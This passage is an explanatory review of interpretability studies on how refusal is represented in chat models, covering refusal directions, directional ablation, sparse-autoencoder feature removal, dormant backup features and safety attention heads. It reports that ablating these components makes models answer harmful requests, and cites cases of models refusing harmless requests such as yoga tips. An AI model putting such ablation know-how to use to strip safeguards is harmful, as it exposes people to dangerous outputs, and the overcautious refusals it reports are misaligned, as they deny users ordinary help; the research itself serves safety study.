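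The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Before any intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. After directional ablation of r, they refused less often and gave answers that a separate classifier marked as unsafe. Adding r made them refuse more often when given 100 harmless instructions. For example, one Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

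The direction therefore passes one test for necessity and one for sufficiency. But Arditi and colleagues chose it because it worked, so the result shows that each model has at least one effective direction and doesn't establish how many others there are.

They also ablated the refusal direction, r, at every layer and token position, which removes the contribution of every component that writes along r. If ten heads each wrote a full-strength refusal signal along r, the ablation would cancel all ten and refusal would stop, even though the model could have lost any nine of them and still refused. The experiment shows that these models had little ability to refuse without using r, but it doesn't show how many components write along r. Some later training methods try to give models a way to refuse that bypasses r.

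### Several directions that each control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) looked for other refusal directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) summarises their result as multiple independent directions and multi-dimensional "concept cones" that mediate refusal. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. For example, a cone with basic directions p and q also contains p + q and 3p + q. In a refusal cone, every one of these sums controls refusal. Even a two-dimensional cone therefore contains infinitely many refusal directions, so the useful count is the number of dimensions.

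Two directions can be orthogonal, or at right angles, without belonging to separate mechanisms. The usual measure of alignment is cosine similarity, which for two vectors of length one is their dot product p·q. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. Ablating one of two orthogonal directions leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers can still connect the two.

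For example, suppose layer 10 writes a signal of strength 3 along p, layer 15 reads it and writes the same amount along an orthogonal direction q, and the output depends only on q. The two directions are part of one pathway. Ablating p before layer 15 leaves that layer nothing to copy, so the signal along q also falls from 3 to 0.

Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter test, representational independence, that would detect this. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged throughout the network. The test has to ablate each direction in turn, because in the example ablating q leaves the signal along p at 3.

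Even directions that pass this test may not be redundant. If p and q are fully independent and removing either one stops refusal, then neither can compensate for the loss of the other, as in the AND gate described earlier. Such directions are therefore closer to single points of failure than to backups.

### One signal with many readings

The findings that one direction is enough and that many directions work are compatible, as a network with only two activation entries illustrates. Suppose both entries store the same harmfulness signal z, so that h = (z, z), and later layers refuse whenever the entries add up to at least 2. Harmless requests have z = 0, and a clearly harmful one has z = 3.

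| Direction removed | Activation left | Sum | Can an observer still read z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 6 | Yes |
| First axis, (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | Yes |
| Second axis, (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | Yes |
| Diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

Almost any direction in this plane can be used to detect z, because only directions at right angles to the diagonal miss it. Many directions also work for steering. Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) to a harmless activation raises the sum to 2 and causes a refusal. But removing just the diagonal direction erases the signal completely. The method of Arditi and colleagues would find this direction directly, because the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one is (3, 3) − (0, 0).

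The number of removals needed depends on which direction the researcher removes first. Someone who starts by removing the first axis will find that z is still readable, remove the second axis too, and perhaps conclude that the signal had two dimensions. This is a risk in studies that erase a signal repeatedly until no detector can find it.

None of this shows how many pathways there are. If one attention head writes both entries, removing that head ends refusal. If two heads write one entry each, the model still refuses after losing either, because 3 is above the threshold. The two networks have identical activations and give identical results for every directional ablation in the table, so distinguishing them requires removing the heads themselves.

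### Eleven kinds of refusal

In the example, the two entries always rise and fall together. Real refusals vary more, since a model may decline a request because it is dangerous, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven categories concern safety and content policy, including one for harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need unsupported abilities, or treat the model as a person.

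Joad and colleagues describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between refusal directions for different categories in Gemma as typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs in their table fall in that range, with 11 below it and 26 above it. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes are nearly the same (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous are close to orthogonal (−0.06). Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because two directions computed from different prompts in the same category usually had a similarity above 0.95. The categories differ in topic as well as in the reason for refusing, so part of the difference may reflect subject matter.

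Despite these angles, the directions had much the same effect when the researchers added them. At the highest strength tested on Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control knob, which makes the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because differences between the directions can't show when the model refuses nearly everything. At 60% of that strength, the crime direction still made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in Qwen, where it had almost no effect on how often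 the model refused.

Ablating a direction gave a less uniform result. After the researchers ablated a single direction derived from safety refusals, the models still refused the following shares of prompts in the four non-safety categories.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
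| Needs unsupported abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Joad and colleagues summarise this as residual refusal of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but Gemma is the only model in which all four categories fall in that range. They also selected the prompts by whether the intact Gemma refused them, so the other two models' columns do not compare refusal before and after the removal. In Gemma's safety categories, 0% to 15% of refusals survived, but Llama still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety category.

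A small change to the two-entry example reproduces both results. Suppose a dangerous request produces the activation (3, 1), an incomplete request produces (1, 3), and the refusal score is again the sum. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.6.

| | Dangerous request | Incomplete request |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the intact network | 4 | 4 |
| Score of a harmless request (0, 0) after adding this activation | 4 | 4 |
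| Score after removing the direction (3, 1) | 0 | 1.6 |
| Score after removing the diagonal | 0 | 0 |

Adding either direction raises the score by the same amount, so the two are interchangeable for steering. Removing the safety direction stops the model from refusing the dangerous request, but leaves the incomplete request with the activation (−0.8, 2.4) and 40% of its score. In general, ablating one direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the length of another, where c is their cosine similarity. Most of the second direction can therefore remain even when the two are quite similar, with 80% left at c = 0.6 and 92% at c = 0.4.

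Continued refusal of incomplete requests is also poor evidence of a second route for refusing dangerous ones. A channel that handles different requests is a backup only if it takes over when the first one fails, and in Gemma little else took over on the safety prompts.

On a shared set of prompts that Gemma normally refuses, removing a single-category direction stopped at most 4% of refusals for ten of the eleven categories, and 14% for the eleventh, crimes. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories stopped 46% on average, as one would expect from the diagonal in the table. But Joad and colleagues also computed two directions from the same dataset using different rules for selecting prompts, and removing one stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals while removing the other stopped 75.8%. Refusal may therefore persist after an ablation because the researcher removed the wrong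 direction.

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for what the directions share. For each of 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 features in one middle layer of Gemma by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. The same 893 features appeared in the top thousand for every category. Joad and colleagues interpret the directions as different mixtures of a common core, plus features for particular topics or styles. But ten of the categories drew on the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes both the feature lists and the directions more alike than they would otherwise be.

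### How many dimensions refusal needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, count dimensions rather than directions. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number t for which a t-dimensional set of directions can reliably induce the behaviour when added and suppress it when removed. Control should improve as the number of dimensions rises to t, then level off. An intervention counts as successful only if the response is also coherent, because a model can stop refusing by outputting nonsense.

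They tested sets of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, built by three statistical methods from 200 pairs of examples. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models, and adding more helped little. All three methods found an effective direction in Qwen, and two of the three did in Llama. Several distinct directions therefore worked, each sufficient on its own, much as in the (z, z) example.

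Wang and colleagues found refusal harder to control in what they call general contexts, where the model is instructed to refuse everything and so declines even to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. To find directions for this behaviour, they compared refusing and cooperative replies to the same harmless questions. In Llama, removing even five dimensions did not stop the refusals. In Qwen, it affected refusals but also made many responses incoherent.

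Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal. Their setup allows a simpler explanation, because they read the activations at different points in the two conditions. For safety refusals they read them at the end of the request, before the model had written anything, and for general refusals at the end of a complete reply. A direction that distinguishes finished refusals from finished answers may describe the text and have little to do with what caused the model to write it. A better-chosen single direction might therefore work even though five of these dimensions failed.

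In the experiment, a harmful request paired with an instruction to refuse everything gives the model two reasons to decline, either of which can produce a refusal. Removing the safety direction did little to suppress refusals that followed from the general instruction. This resembles the example of two rocks thrown at one bottle, but the second cause here comes from the prompt, and the model has no spare route for the harmfulness signal itself.

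### Whether different vectors use the same components

Directions at wide angles to each other could still be separate controls if each acted on different parts of the network. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this by tracing the effect of steering through individual connections between components. They obtained refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways, one by taking the difference of averages and two by training a vector to produce the wanted responses. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42.

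For each vector, Cheng and colleagues estimated how much every connection after the steered layer contributed to the change in the output. They then kept the most important connections active under steering and held the others at their unsteered values. For the difference-of-averages vector, roughly 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. The other 90% recovered almost none of it on their own, so they did not contain a second complete route.

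The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more. Overlapping circuits can still function differently, so the researchers also swapped the circuits between vectors. A circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another, while a random circuit of twice the size recovered less than 10%. Different vectors therefore act through largely the same components, at least when added at the same layer, and shouldn't be counted as separate pathways.

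Cheng and colleagues also found that steering affects attention heads mainly by changing what information they move, and less by changing which positions they draw it from. Freezing the choice of positions at its unsteered state reduced the effect of steering by only 9% on average across three models, while freezing the information moved reduced it by 64%.

In a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Cheng and colleagues set randomly chosen entries of the steering vectors to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 40% of the entries missing, which they take as a sign that the refusal signal is redundantly distributed across dimensions. But a vector that loses 40% of its entries at random keeps about 60% of its strength along the original direction, and steering will still work if that is above the level needed to change the response. The result is therefore evidence that the full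 vectors were stronger than necessary, which can be true without the entries being separate channels.

All of these measurements concern the effect of an added vector. Grant and colleagues showed in a tiny network that an added vector can act through a pathway that natural inputs never use, so the circuit for steering may differ from the circuit for ordinary refusal.

### Redundancy across layers

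A replication on Llama-3.1-8B in July 2026 seemed to show another kind of redundancy, between the model's 32 layers. The experimenter removed refusal in three ways. The first method, from Arditi and colleagues, ablated one direction at every layer. The second ablated a different direction at each layer, computed from that layer's own activations. The third did the same but skipped the layer whose direction had the strongest effect. The model complied with 97%, 97% and 98% of 100 harmful requests, respectively. Since skipping the strongest layer made no difference, the experimenter concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

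The third experiment removed the signal everywhere except at one layer, so it could at most show whether that layer can produce refusal by itself. A test of whether the layer is necessary would remove its contribution and leave the other 31 layers alone.

It cannot show that either, because of how the residual stream works. For example, one ten-layer network might write a refusal signal only at layer 5, while another might write one at full strength at each of layers 5 and 8.

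| Intervention | Only layer 5 writes | Layers 5 and 8 write |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the stream at all ten layers | No refusal | No refusal |
| Ablate the stream at every layer except 5 | No refusal | No refusal |
| Stop layer 5 from writing, change nothing else | No refusal | Refusal |

In the second row, layer 5 writes its signal as usual and the ablation at layer 6 deletes it, so the outcome is the same whether or not the network is redundant. The two networks' outcomes differ in the third row, because the intervention there stops one layer from contributing without deleting what other layers have written.

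Similar refusal directions in many layers can all come from one signal copied forward through the network, so finding them is weak evidence of redundant encoding.

The compliance percentages were also too high to reveal differences between the methods. Under the first two methods, the few responses not counted as compliance were full answers containing a word such as "cannot", so the true rate for both was effectively 100%. A continuous refusal score did differ, falling to −3.67 when the experimenter removed one direction everywhere but only to −0.98 and −0.96 under the two layer-by-layer methods. Removing each layer's own direction was therefore the weaker intervention, which would be odd if every layer held its own copy of the signal and the others were merely incomplete.

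### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the direction can reflect the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both. Khindkar and Povarova report that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode recognition and refusal separately, at different token positions.

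Joad and colleagues' results suggest that the usual refusal direction tracks harmfulness more than refusal. They computed the difference in activations between harmless requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. Because both sets are harmless, this difference should mainly reflect refusal. Its cosine similarity with the usual direction was only about 0.1. However, harmless requests that a model refuses are unusual prompts, and the direction computed from them was less stable than the others.

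Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined harm and refusal signals in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that reasons in writing before it answers. They computed a harm direction from harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction from responses that refused and responses that complied. The two directions were nearly orthogonal at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The difference between refused and complied cases along the harm direction was largest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal grew steadily through the network and was largest in the final layer.

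The harm and refusal signals are orthogonal and appear in different layers, but the steering results suggest that the harm signal leads to the refusal signal, so the two may not be redundant channels. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests that the model had answered and added the harm direction in an early-to-middle layer at every step of the response. The model then refused 65% of them, compared with 4% of harmless requests. A random vector of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. Adding the refusal direction did not reliably cause refusals and changed at most one response out of five.

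The signal also needed time to take effect. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction during a single pass through the network, its influence faded within about two layers and was gone at the output. They infer that the model carries the decision forward through the text it generates, but they tested this only in Sarvam-30B. A model that does not reason in writing may work differently.

If recognising harm feeds into the decision to refuse, the two are successive steps and neither can replace the other. The model could then answer a harmful request either because it fails to recognise the harm or because it recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Its behaviour across languages looks like the second kind of failure. Its harm directions in English and in the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of 0.90, but it refused less reliably in the Indian languages. All the study's interventions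 increased refusal, so they do not directly show that removing either signal would stop it.

The components involved also differed by language. In most layers, Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 specialised sub-networks called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The overlap between the lists for English and the Indian languages fell from 43% in the middle of the network to 3% at the end. A multilingual model can therefore have several routes to refusal but no redundancy in any one language, unless the route for one language can take over for another.

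The distinction between recognising harm and deciding to refuse may also explain a result from Wang and colleagues. Removing the safety direction stopped refusals even when the model was instructed to decline harmful requests, but it had little effect when the model was instructed to refuse everything. Only the first instruction requires the model to recognise harm. If the safety direction mainly represents whether a request is harmful, removing it would stop the model from following the first instruction but not the second.

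### What ablation does to the form of a refusal

Refusal is also harder to count than these percentages suggest, because an intervention can change how a model declines without changing whether it declines. Khindkar and Povarova compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. They ablated sparse autoencoder features associated with each kind.

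Removing the features for questions about the model mostly changed how it worded its refusals, and it revealed little more than before. A program that looks for typical refusal phrases recorded a fall in refusals of such questions from 100% to 35%. A language model was also used to judge the responses. Before the removal, it classed 65% as formal refusals and 35% as deflections, which avoid the question without openly declining. Afterwards, it classed 40% as refusals, 50% as deflections and 10% as neither. The evaluation used at most 20 prompts per category, so the exact shares are uncertain.

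Removing the features for harmful requests had a larger effect, reducing refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%. Removing them in a late layer also changed the style of the responses. The model warned that the request was dangerous or that the substance was toxic, instead of saying that it could not provide instructions.

Adding a direction can by itself change the form of a refusal. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmfulness direction while the model was declining ten questions about itself. Words related to danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens, while random directions of the same size gave between 1.1 and 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its refusals now mentioned harm instead of describing it as an AI assistant. In the reverse experiment, adding the direction for questions about the model while it responded to harmful requests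 had a much weaker effect.

Joad and colleagues found similar differences in refusal style among their 11 directions. When they steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of its refusals of harmful prompts cited its own limitations. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it answered that an AI assistant is not capable of stealing. The directions for hate speech and crime mostly produced objections based on safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where even the direction for treating the model as a person most often led to refusals based on safety.

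A refusal may still protect the user if it changes from an objection on principle to a statement of inability, but phrase matching can miss it or mistake a full answer for a refusal. Joad and colleagues compared two automatic methods with three human annotators on responses to 450 prompts designed to be hard to classify. Where the humans agreed, a trained classifier matched them 96% of the time and phrase matching 90%. The humans disagreed on about 11% of the responses, including some in which the model asked for clarification or stated a limitation and then gave partial help.

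## Refusal features that switch on only after others are removed

Ablating the refusal direction removes the contributions of every component that writes along it at once, so finding backups requires removing smaller pieces. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) removed sparse autoencoder features from two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Many of the features whose removal mattered were inactive until other features were removed. This is the most direct evidence so far of backup components for a safety behaviour, though it depends heavily on how the autoencoders decompose each network's activations.

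### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed vector per feature, each multiplied by its strength. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

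ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W terms are matrices and the b terms are constant offsets. The function σ sets weak values to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. Training brings the rebuilt activation ĥ close to h while keeping the number of active features small.

The same activation can often be split in more than one way. For example, (3, 4) is 3 times the vector (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), but it is also 5 times (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder that has learned all three vectors will tend to use the last one, because that requires only one active feature.

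To ablate a set of features, Prakash and colleagues set their strengths to zero, rebuilt the activation and added back the error h − ĥ, so that the network kept what the autoencoder had failed to capture. Ablating features that are already at zero therefore leaves the activation h exactly as it was, and the study's main argument depends on this.

### Three stages of searching

For each harmful prompt, Prakash and colleagues started with the features whose decoder vectors were most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They enlarged this set until ablating it made the model answer. They used a separate classifier to check whether each answer was harmful, so incoherent replies did not count.

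The second stage pruned the set using the probability that the reply begins with "I", as in "I can't help with that", which closely tracks refusal. The researchers ablated the remaining candidates with and without a small random block of features, and discarded the block if it made little difference to this probability. Because other candidates are ablated during each check, the search can find backups that removing one feature at a time would miss. A useless feature can survive if it shares a block with a useful one, so the researchers repeated the pruning with three random seeds and kept only the features that survived every time.

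The third stage looked for related features with a factorization machine, a statistical model that makes predictions from single features and from pairs:

ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i, wᵢ is its own weight, and the second sum runs over all pairs. Each feature also has a short vector vᵢ, and the weight of a pair is the dot product of its two vectors. For a thousand features with ten-entry vectors, this means fitting 10,000 vector entries instead of a separate weight for each of the 499,500 pairs.

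Prakash and colleagues trained this model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it reached 98% accuracy. They then added features whose vectors resembled those of features they had already found. The model learned which features occur together in harmful prompts, but it was not trained on the effects of removing them, so the researchers still had to test its suggestions by removing features.

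Prakash and colleagues also picked features in Llama by their weights in a simpler model that has no terms for pairs of features. Ablating those features worked on only 101 of 861 harmful prompts (12%), compared with 57% for the third-stage set. They conclude that refusal features interact in a fundamentally non-linear way. But the comparison favored the factorization machine, because its features were chosen for their similarity to ones that had already passed a removal test, and this could explain much of the gap.

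### Silent features that still matter

After pruning, the researchers checked whether the features were active on the prompts for which they had been selected. Most were not.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features left after pruning | 110 | 2,538 |
| Silent on the prompts concerned | 77 (70%) | 1,656 (65%) |
| Prompts answered with all features ablated | about 603 of 861 | about 284 of 861 |
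| Prompts answered with silent features left out of the ablation | 372 | 103 |

When the silent features were left out, the ablation failed on about 38% of the Llama prompts and 64% of the Gemma prompts where the full ablation had worked. Ablating these features would have made no difference if they had stayed silent, so at least some of them must have become active once the other features were removed and helped keep the model from answering.

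This pattern is expected of a backup, because ablating a silent feature holds it at zero, its value in the intact network. Parallel pathways and suppressors would have been active before any features were removed.

The argument applies to the silent features as a group. Pruning kept or discarded whole blocks of features, so some of the 77 may do nothing, and the experiment does not show how many are needed.

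A feature that reads zero may also be partly active already, because the autoencoder records only inputs that reach a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the feature's input in the intact network is 0.9. The autoencoder records zero, and the 0.9 goes into the error term, which the ablation procedure preserves. If removing other features raises the input to 1.1, the feature registers, and ablating it deletes the full 1.1. The network's own signal has grown by only 0.2, so most of the apparent backup was active before the other features were removed. Measuring each feature's input before the threshold, as well as its output, would distinguish this case from a real backup.

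### The role of the first token

Prakash and colleagues next ablated the active features and recorded where the silent, redundant ones became active. In Llama, 74% of the redundant features became active on system tokens, which the chat format adds around the user's request. About 97% of these did so on the first token, a fixed marker that opens every input. In Gemma, the redundant features became active on a wider range of tokens, although the first token was still the most common, at 16%.

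The Llama result is strange because a feature that switches on at the first token cannot be detecting that the request is harmful. In these models, activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so the first token's activations in the intact network are the same whatever the request. The feature must be responding to the ablation at that position.

Later positions can still attend to the first token, so a change there could make the model more inclined to refuse in general. But the first token contains no information about the request, so this would not be a second channel for the harmfulness signal. If this account is right, the same ablation might also make Llama refuse some harmless requests, which would be easy to test.

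The activity could also be a side effect of disturbing the first token. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier study of the same two models, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) excluded this token because its activations are abnormally large and they found them uninformative. They thought any apparent importance of features there was probably noise. This objection applies less to Gemma's redundant features, because most of their activity is at other tokens.

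To select prompts for these measurements, Prakash and colleagues say they ablated only the silent features and discarded prompts on which this had no effect. Taken literally, this would discard exactly the prompts on which the features were fully dormant. They may instead have compared ablations with and without the silent features, but their description leaves it unclear which prompts the 74% refers to.

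### Amplifying the dormant features

Prakash and colleagues tested what the redundant features do when active by setting them to fixed positive values on the first token while the models answered harmless requests. The appendices to the Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) version of the paper list the replies to five such requests. With moderate amplification, Gemma titled its pasta recipe "A Recipe for Disaster" and called meditation potentially harmful. With stronger amplification, it refused to help with the pasta and said meditation was illegal. When the features were amplified further, its sentences became fragmented.

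Llama never clearly refused. Its replies became repetitive and sometimes ended in a string of "no". Prakash and colleagues think this may show a tendency to refuse, but it could equally show that the model was breaking down.

The Gemma replies suggest that these features can produce refusals when they are active, as a backup would need to. However, the test used only five requests, and Prakash and colleagues report no comparison with amplified random features. Khindkar and Povarova made that comparison in the larger Gemma-2-9B, using features that are normally active on harmful requests. Amplifying these features made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, including one about learning Spanish, while amplifying random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. Gemma's refusals under amplification are therefore probably not specific to dormant features.

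Amplification also has effects unrelated to refusal. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying refusal features made a model perform worse on several standard tests, even on safe inputs.

### Llama and Gemma compared

The two models differed most when Prakash and colleagues ablated only the features added in the third stage. Llama then answered 330 of 372 prompts (89%), while Gemma answered only 8 (3%).

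These percentages have different bases. The Llama percentage is based on the 372 prompts where ablation had worked without the silent features. The corresponding number for Gemma is 103, but 8 prompts are 3% of about 267, which matches the number of prompts where the full third-stage ablation worked. The gap between Llama and Gemma is large with either base, at 89% and 8% using the first and 67% and 3% using the second.

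The second-stage and third-stage features behind the Llama figure look more like parts of one pathway than separate routes to refusal, with the third-stage features supplying much of the signal to the second-stage ones. Removing the third-stage features alone usually ended refusal, so on most of those prompts they were necessary rather than redundant. Their removal also switched off 12% of the active second-stage features on average and weakened the rest by 81%.

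In Gemma, ablating the third-stage features switched off only 3% of the active second-stage features and did not weaken the rest, but ablating the second-stage features switched off every third-stage feature. The third-stage features seem to depend on the second-stage features and cannot take over from them. In both models, then, the evidence for backups comes from the silent features found in the second stage.

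Refusal in Gemma may have "a more diffuse mechanism", as Prakash and colleagues suggest, but the search also differed between the models. Llama's replies broke down when the researchers ablated more than a small set of candidates, so they kept its sets small. They could ablate much larger sets in Gemma, which helps explain why it ended up with 23 times as many features. The autoencoders were also of different types, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that this is why simple feature-selection methods worked better on Llama.

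For two-thirds of the prompts, Gemma still did not give a harmful answer even with every selected feature ablated. It may have further backups, or the search may have missed features that were active all along. Khindkar and Povarova's result in Gemma-2-9B, where 55% of refusals survived, is ambiguous in the same way, and is harder to interpret because they ablated features at only one layer at a time. Llama and Gemma differ in maker, training and size, so comparing one model from each family cannot show which of these differences matters.

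### How much depends on the autoencoder

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different starting point, or seed, can produce different features from the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B. The problem was worse for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, which is how the ones for Llama in this study were trained. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend repeating the analysis with several autoencoders. (The three seeds in their pruning stage varied the random blocks, while the autoencoders stayed the same.)

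The overlap between seeds depends on the size of the autoencoder. In one set of comparisons, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of features when there were 512, but only 54.5% when there were 32,768. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary.

Whether a researcher finds a dormant feature can depend on the choice of autoencoder. Suppose the refusal signal in some layer falls from 5 to 2 when an experimenter ablates earlier features. One autoencoder might represent the signal with a single feature, which simply gets weaker. A second might have separate features for strong and weak refusal signals, so the ablation switches the strong-signal feature off and the weak-signal feature on. A researcher using the second autoencoder would report a dormant feature, although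 the network is the same in both cases.

This kind of splitting could inflate the number of refusal features generally. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) split a refusal direction in a small model into several features and found that one of them, which writes the opening word of the refusal, accounts for the direction's causal effect. The paper warns that the features' identities are uncertain because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations. It intervened only on that one feature, so the others may still contribute.

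Gerasimov and colleagues give some reason to think instability is less damaging than it sounds. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and compared features that almost always reappeared with features that almost never did. Each unstable feature had little effect on the model's predictions, and many responded to punctuation, formatting or word fragments. As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. A result about a whole group of features might therefore hold for a new autoencoder even if few of the features reappear.

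About 31% of the dormant features in Llama have descriptions that mention punctuation or programming syntax, and features of this kind tend to be unstable. Repeating the experiment with a new autoencoder could show whether a similar group still switches on.

It is also uncertain what each feature represents. Prakash and colleagues assigned Llama's features to five categories of harm according to which prompts activated them. They then asked three people to label a sample of 70 features, including 30 random ones, using the features' descriptions and the texts that activated them most. The two sets of labels agreed only 13.42% of the time. This may be due more to the activation labels than to the features, since any activation at all counted. Of 23 randomly chosen features that fired on at least one category, 15 fired on all five. The ablation results do not depend on the labels.

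### Damage and missing controls

Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how much an ablation impairs a model in general. It rises as the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Prakash and colleagues measured the following losses on a large collection of ordinary text.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.46 | 3.40 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 2.46 | 3.46 |
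| Selected features ablated | 3.35 | 3.55 |

They describe the loss from feature ablation as slightly higher than the loss from ablating the direction. This is fair for Gemma, but for Llama the rise of 0.89 means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell to about 41% of its previous value. Llama still worked well enough to produce answers that the classifier judged harmful, but the damage might partly explain why it failed to refuse. Yeo and colleagues used far fewer features per prompt and raised Llama's loss on text from the same collection by only 0.12, so this much damage is avoidable.

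As a control, Prakash and colleagues ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Llama answered none of the harmful prompts and Gemma answered five. This rules out that removing any set of active features is enough to suppress refusal, but it isn't a proper control for the dormant features. A better control would instead ablate other features that also switch on after the initial ablation and whose removal does similar damage to the model's predictions. If ablating those had no effect on refusal, the case for specific backups would be much stronger.

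### Related results in other experiments

There seems to be no published replication of the dormant-feature result, and both models are small by current standards. Yeo and colleagues found something close to the opposite in the same two models. Suppressing features related to particular kinds of harm weakened the refusal features by about half, while suppressing random features weakened them by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

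Both findings can be correct. Yeo and colleagues tracked a fixed set of refusal features that normally respond to harmful requests, and such features should weaken when they lose their input. Other features could have switched on without being measured. Yeo and colleagues also reversed the harm features' activity instead of setting it to zero, which could have weakened the refusal features more than removal would.

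The closest work to a follow-up is *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), in which Swain and Dutta studied five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They distinguished two reasons a feature may be silent. Either the input does not drive it, or the input drives it but other active features hold it below its threshold. A feature silent for the second reason would switch on if those other features were removed, so this suppression could explain the dormant features in Llama and Gemma.

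Swain and Dutta looked for refusal features that other features suppress, but did not test whether those features take over when the usual ones are lost. Some of their results are evidence against redundancy. Zeroing just one feature ended refusal in 82.5% of the trials in which they tested it, so no backup made up for its loss on those prompts.

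## Refusal heads and neurons in models of different sizes and makers

Attention heads and neurons are parts of the language model itself, while the features in a sparse autoencoder depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Researchers can therefore compare models from different makers by removing heads or neurons, without first training a second network for each model. The results range from a chat model that lost most of its refusals when one head was removed to a model that still refused nearly everything after fifty neurons were removed.

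### Safety heads in early chat models

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for single attention heads that refusal depends on. For each harmful request, they ablated one head at a time and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Removing the head with the largest effect on each request, about 0.006% of the parameters, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-chat answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, which other developers trained from the same base model, the share rose from 27% to 55%. The removal ended about 63% of refusals in Llama-2 and 38% in Vicuna.

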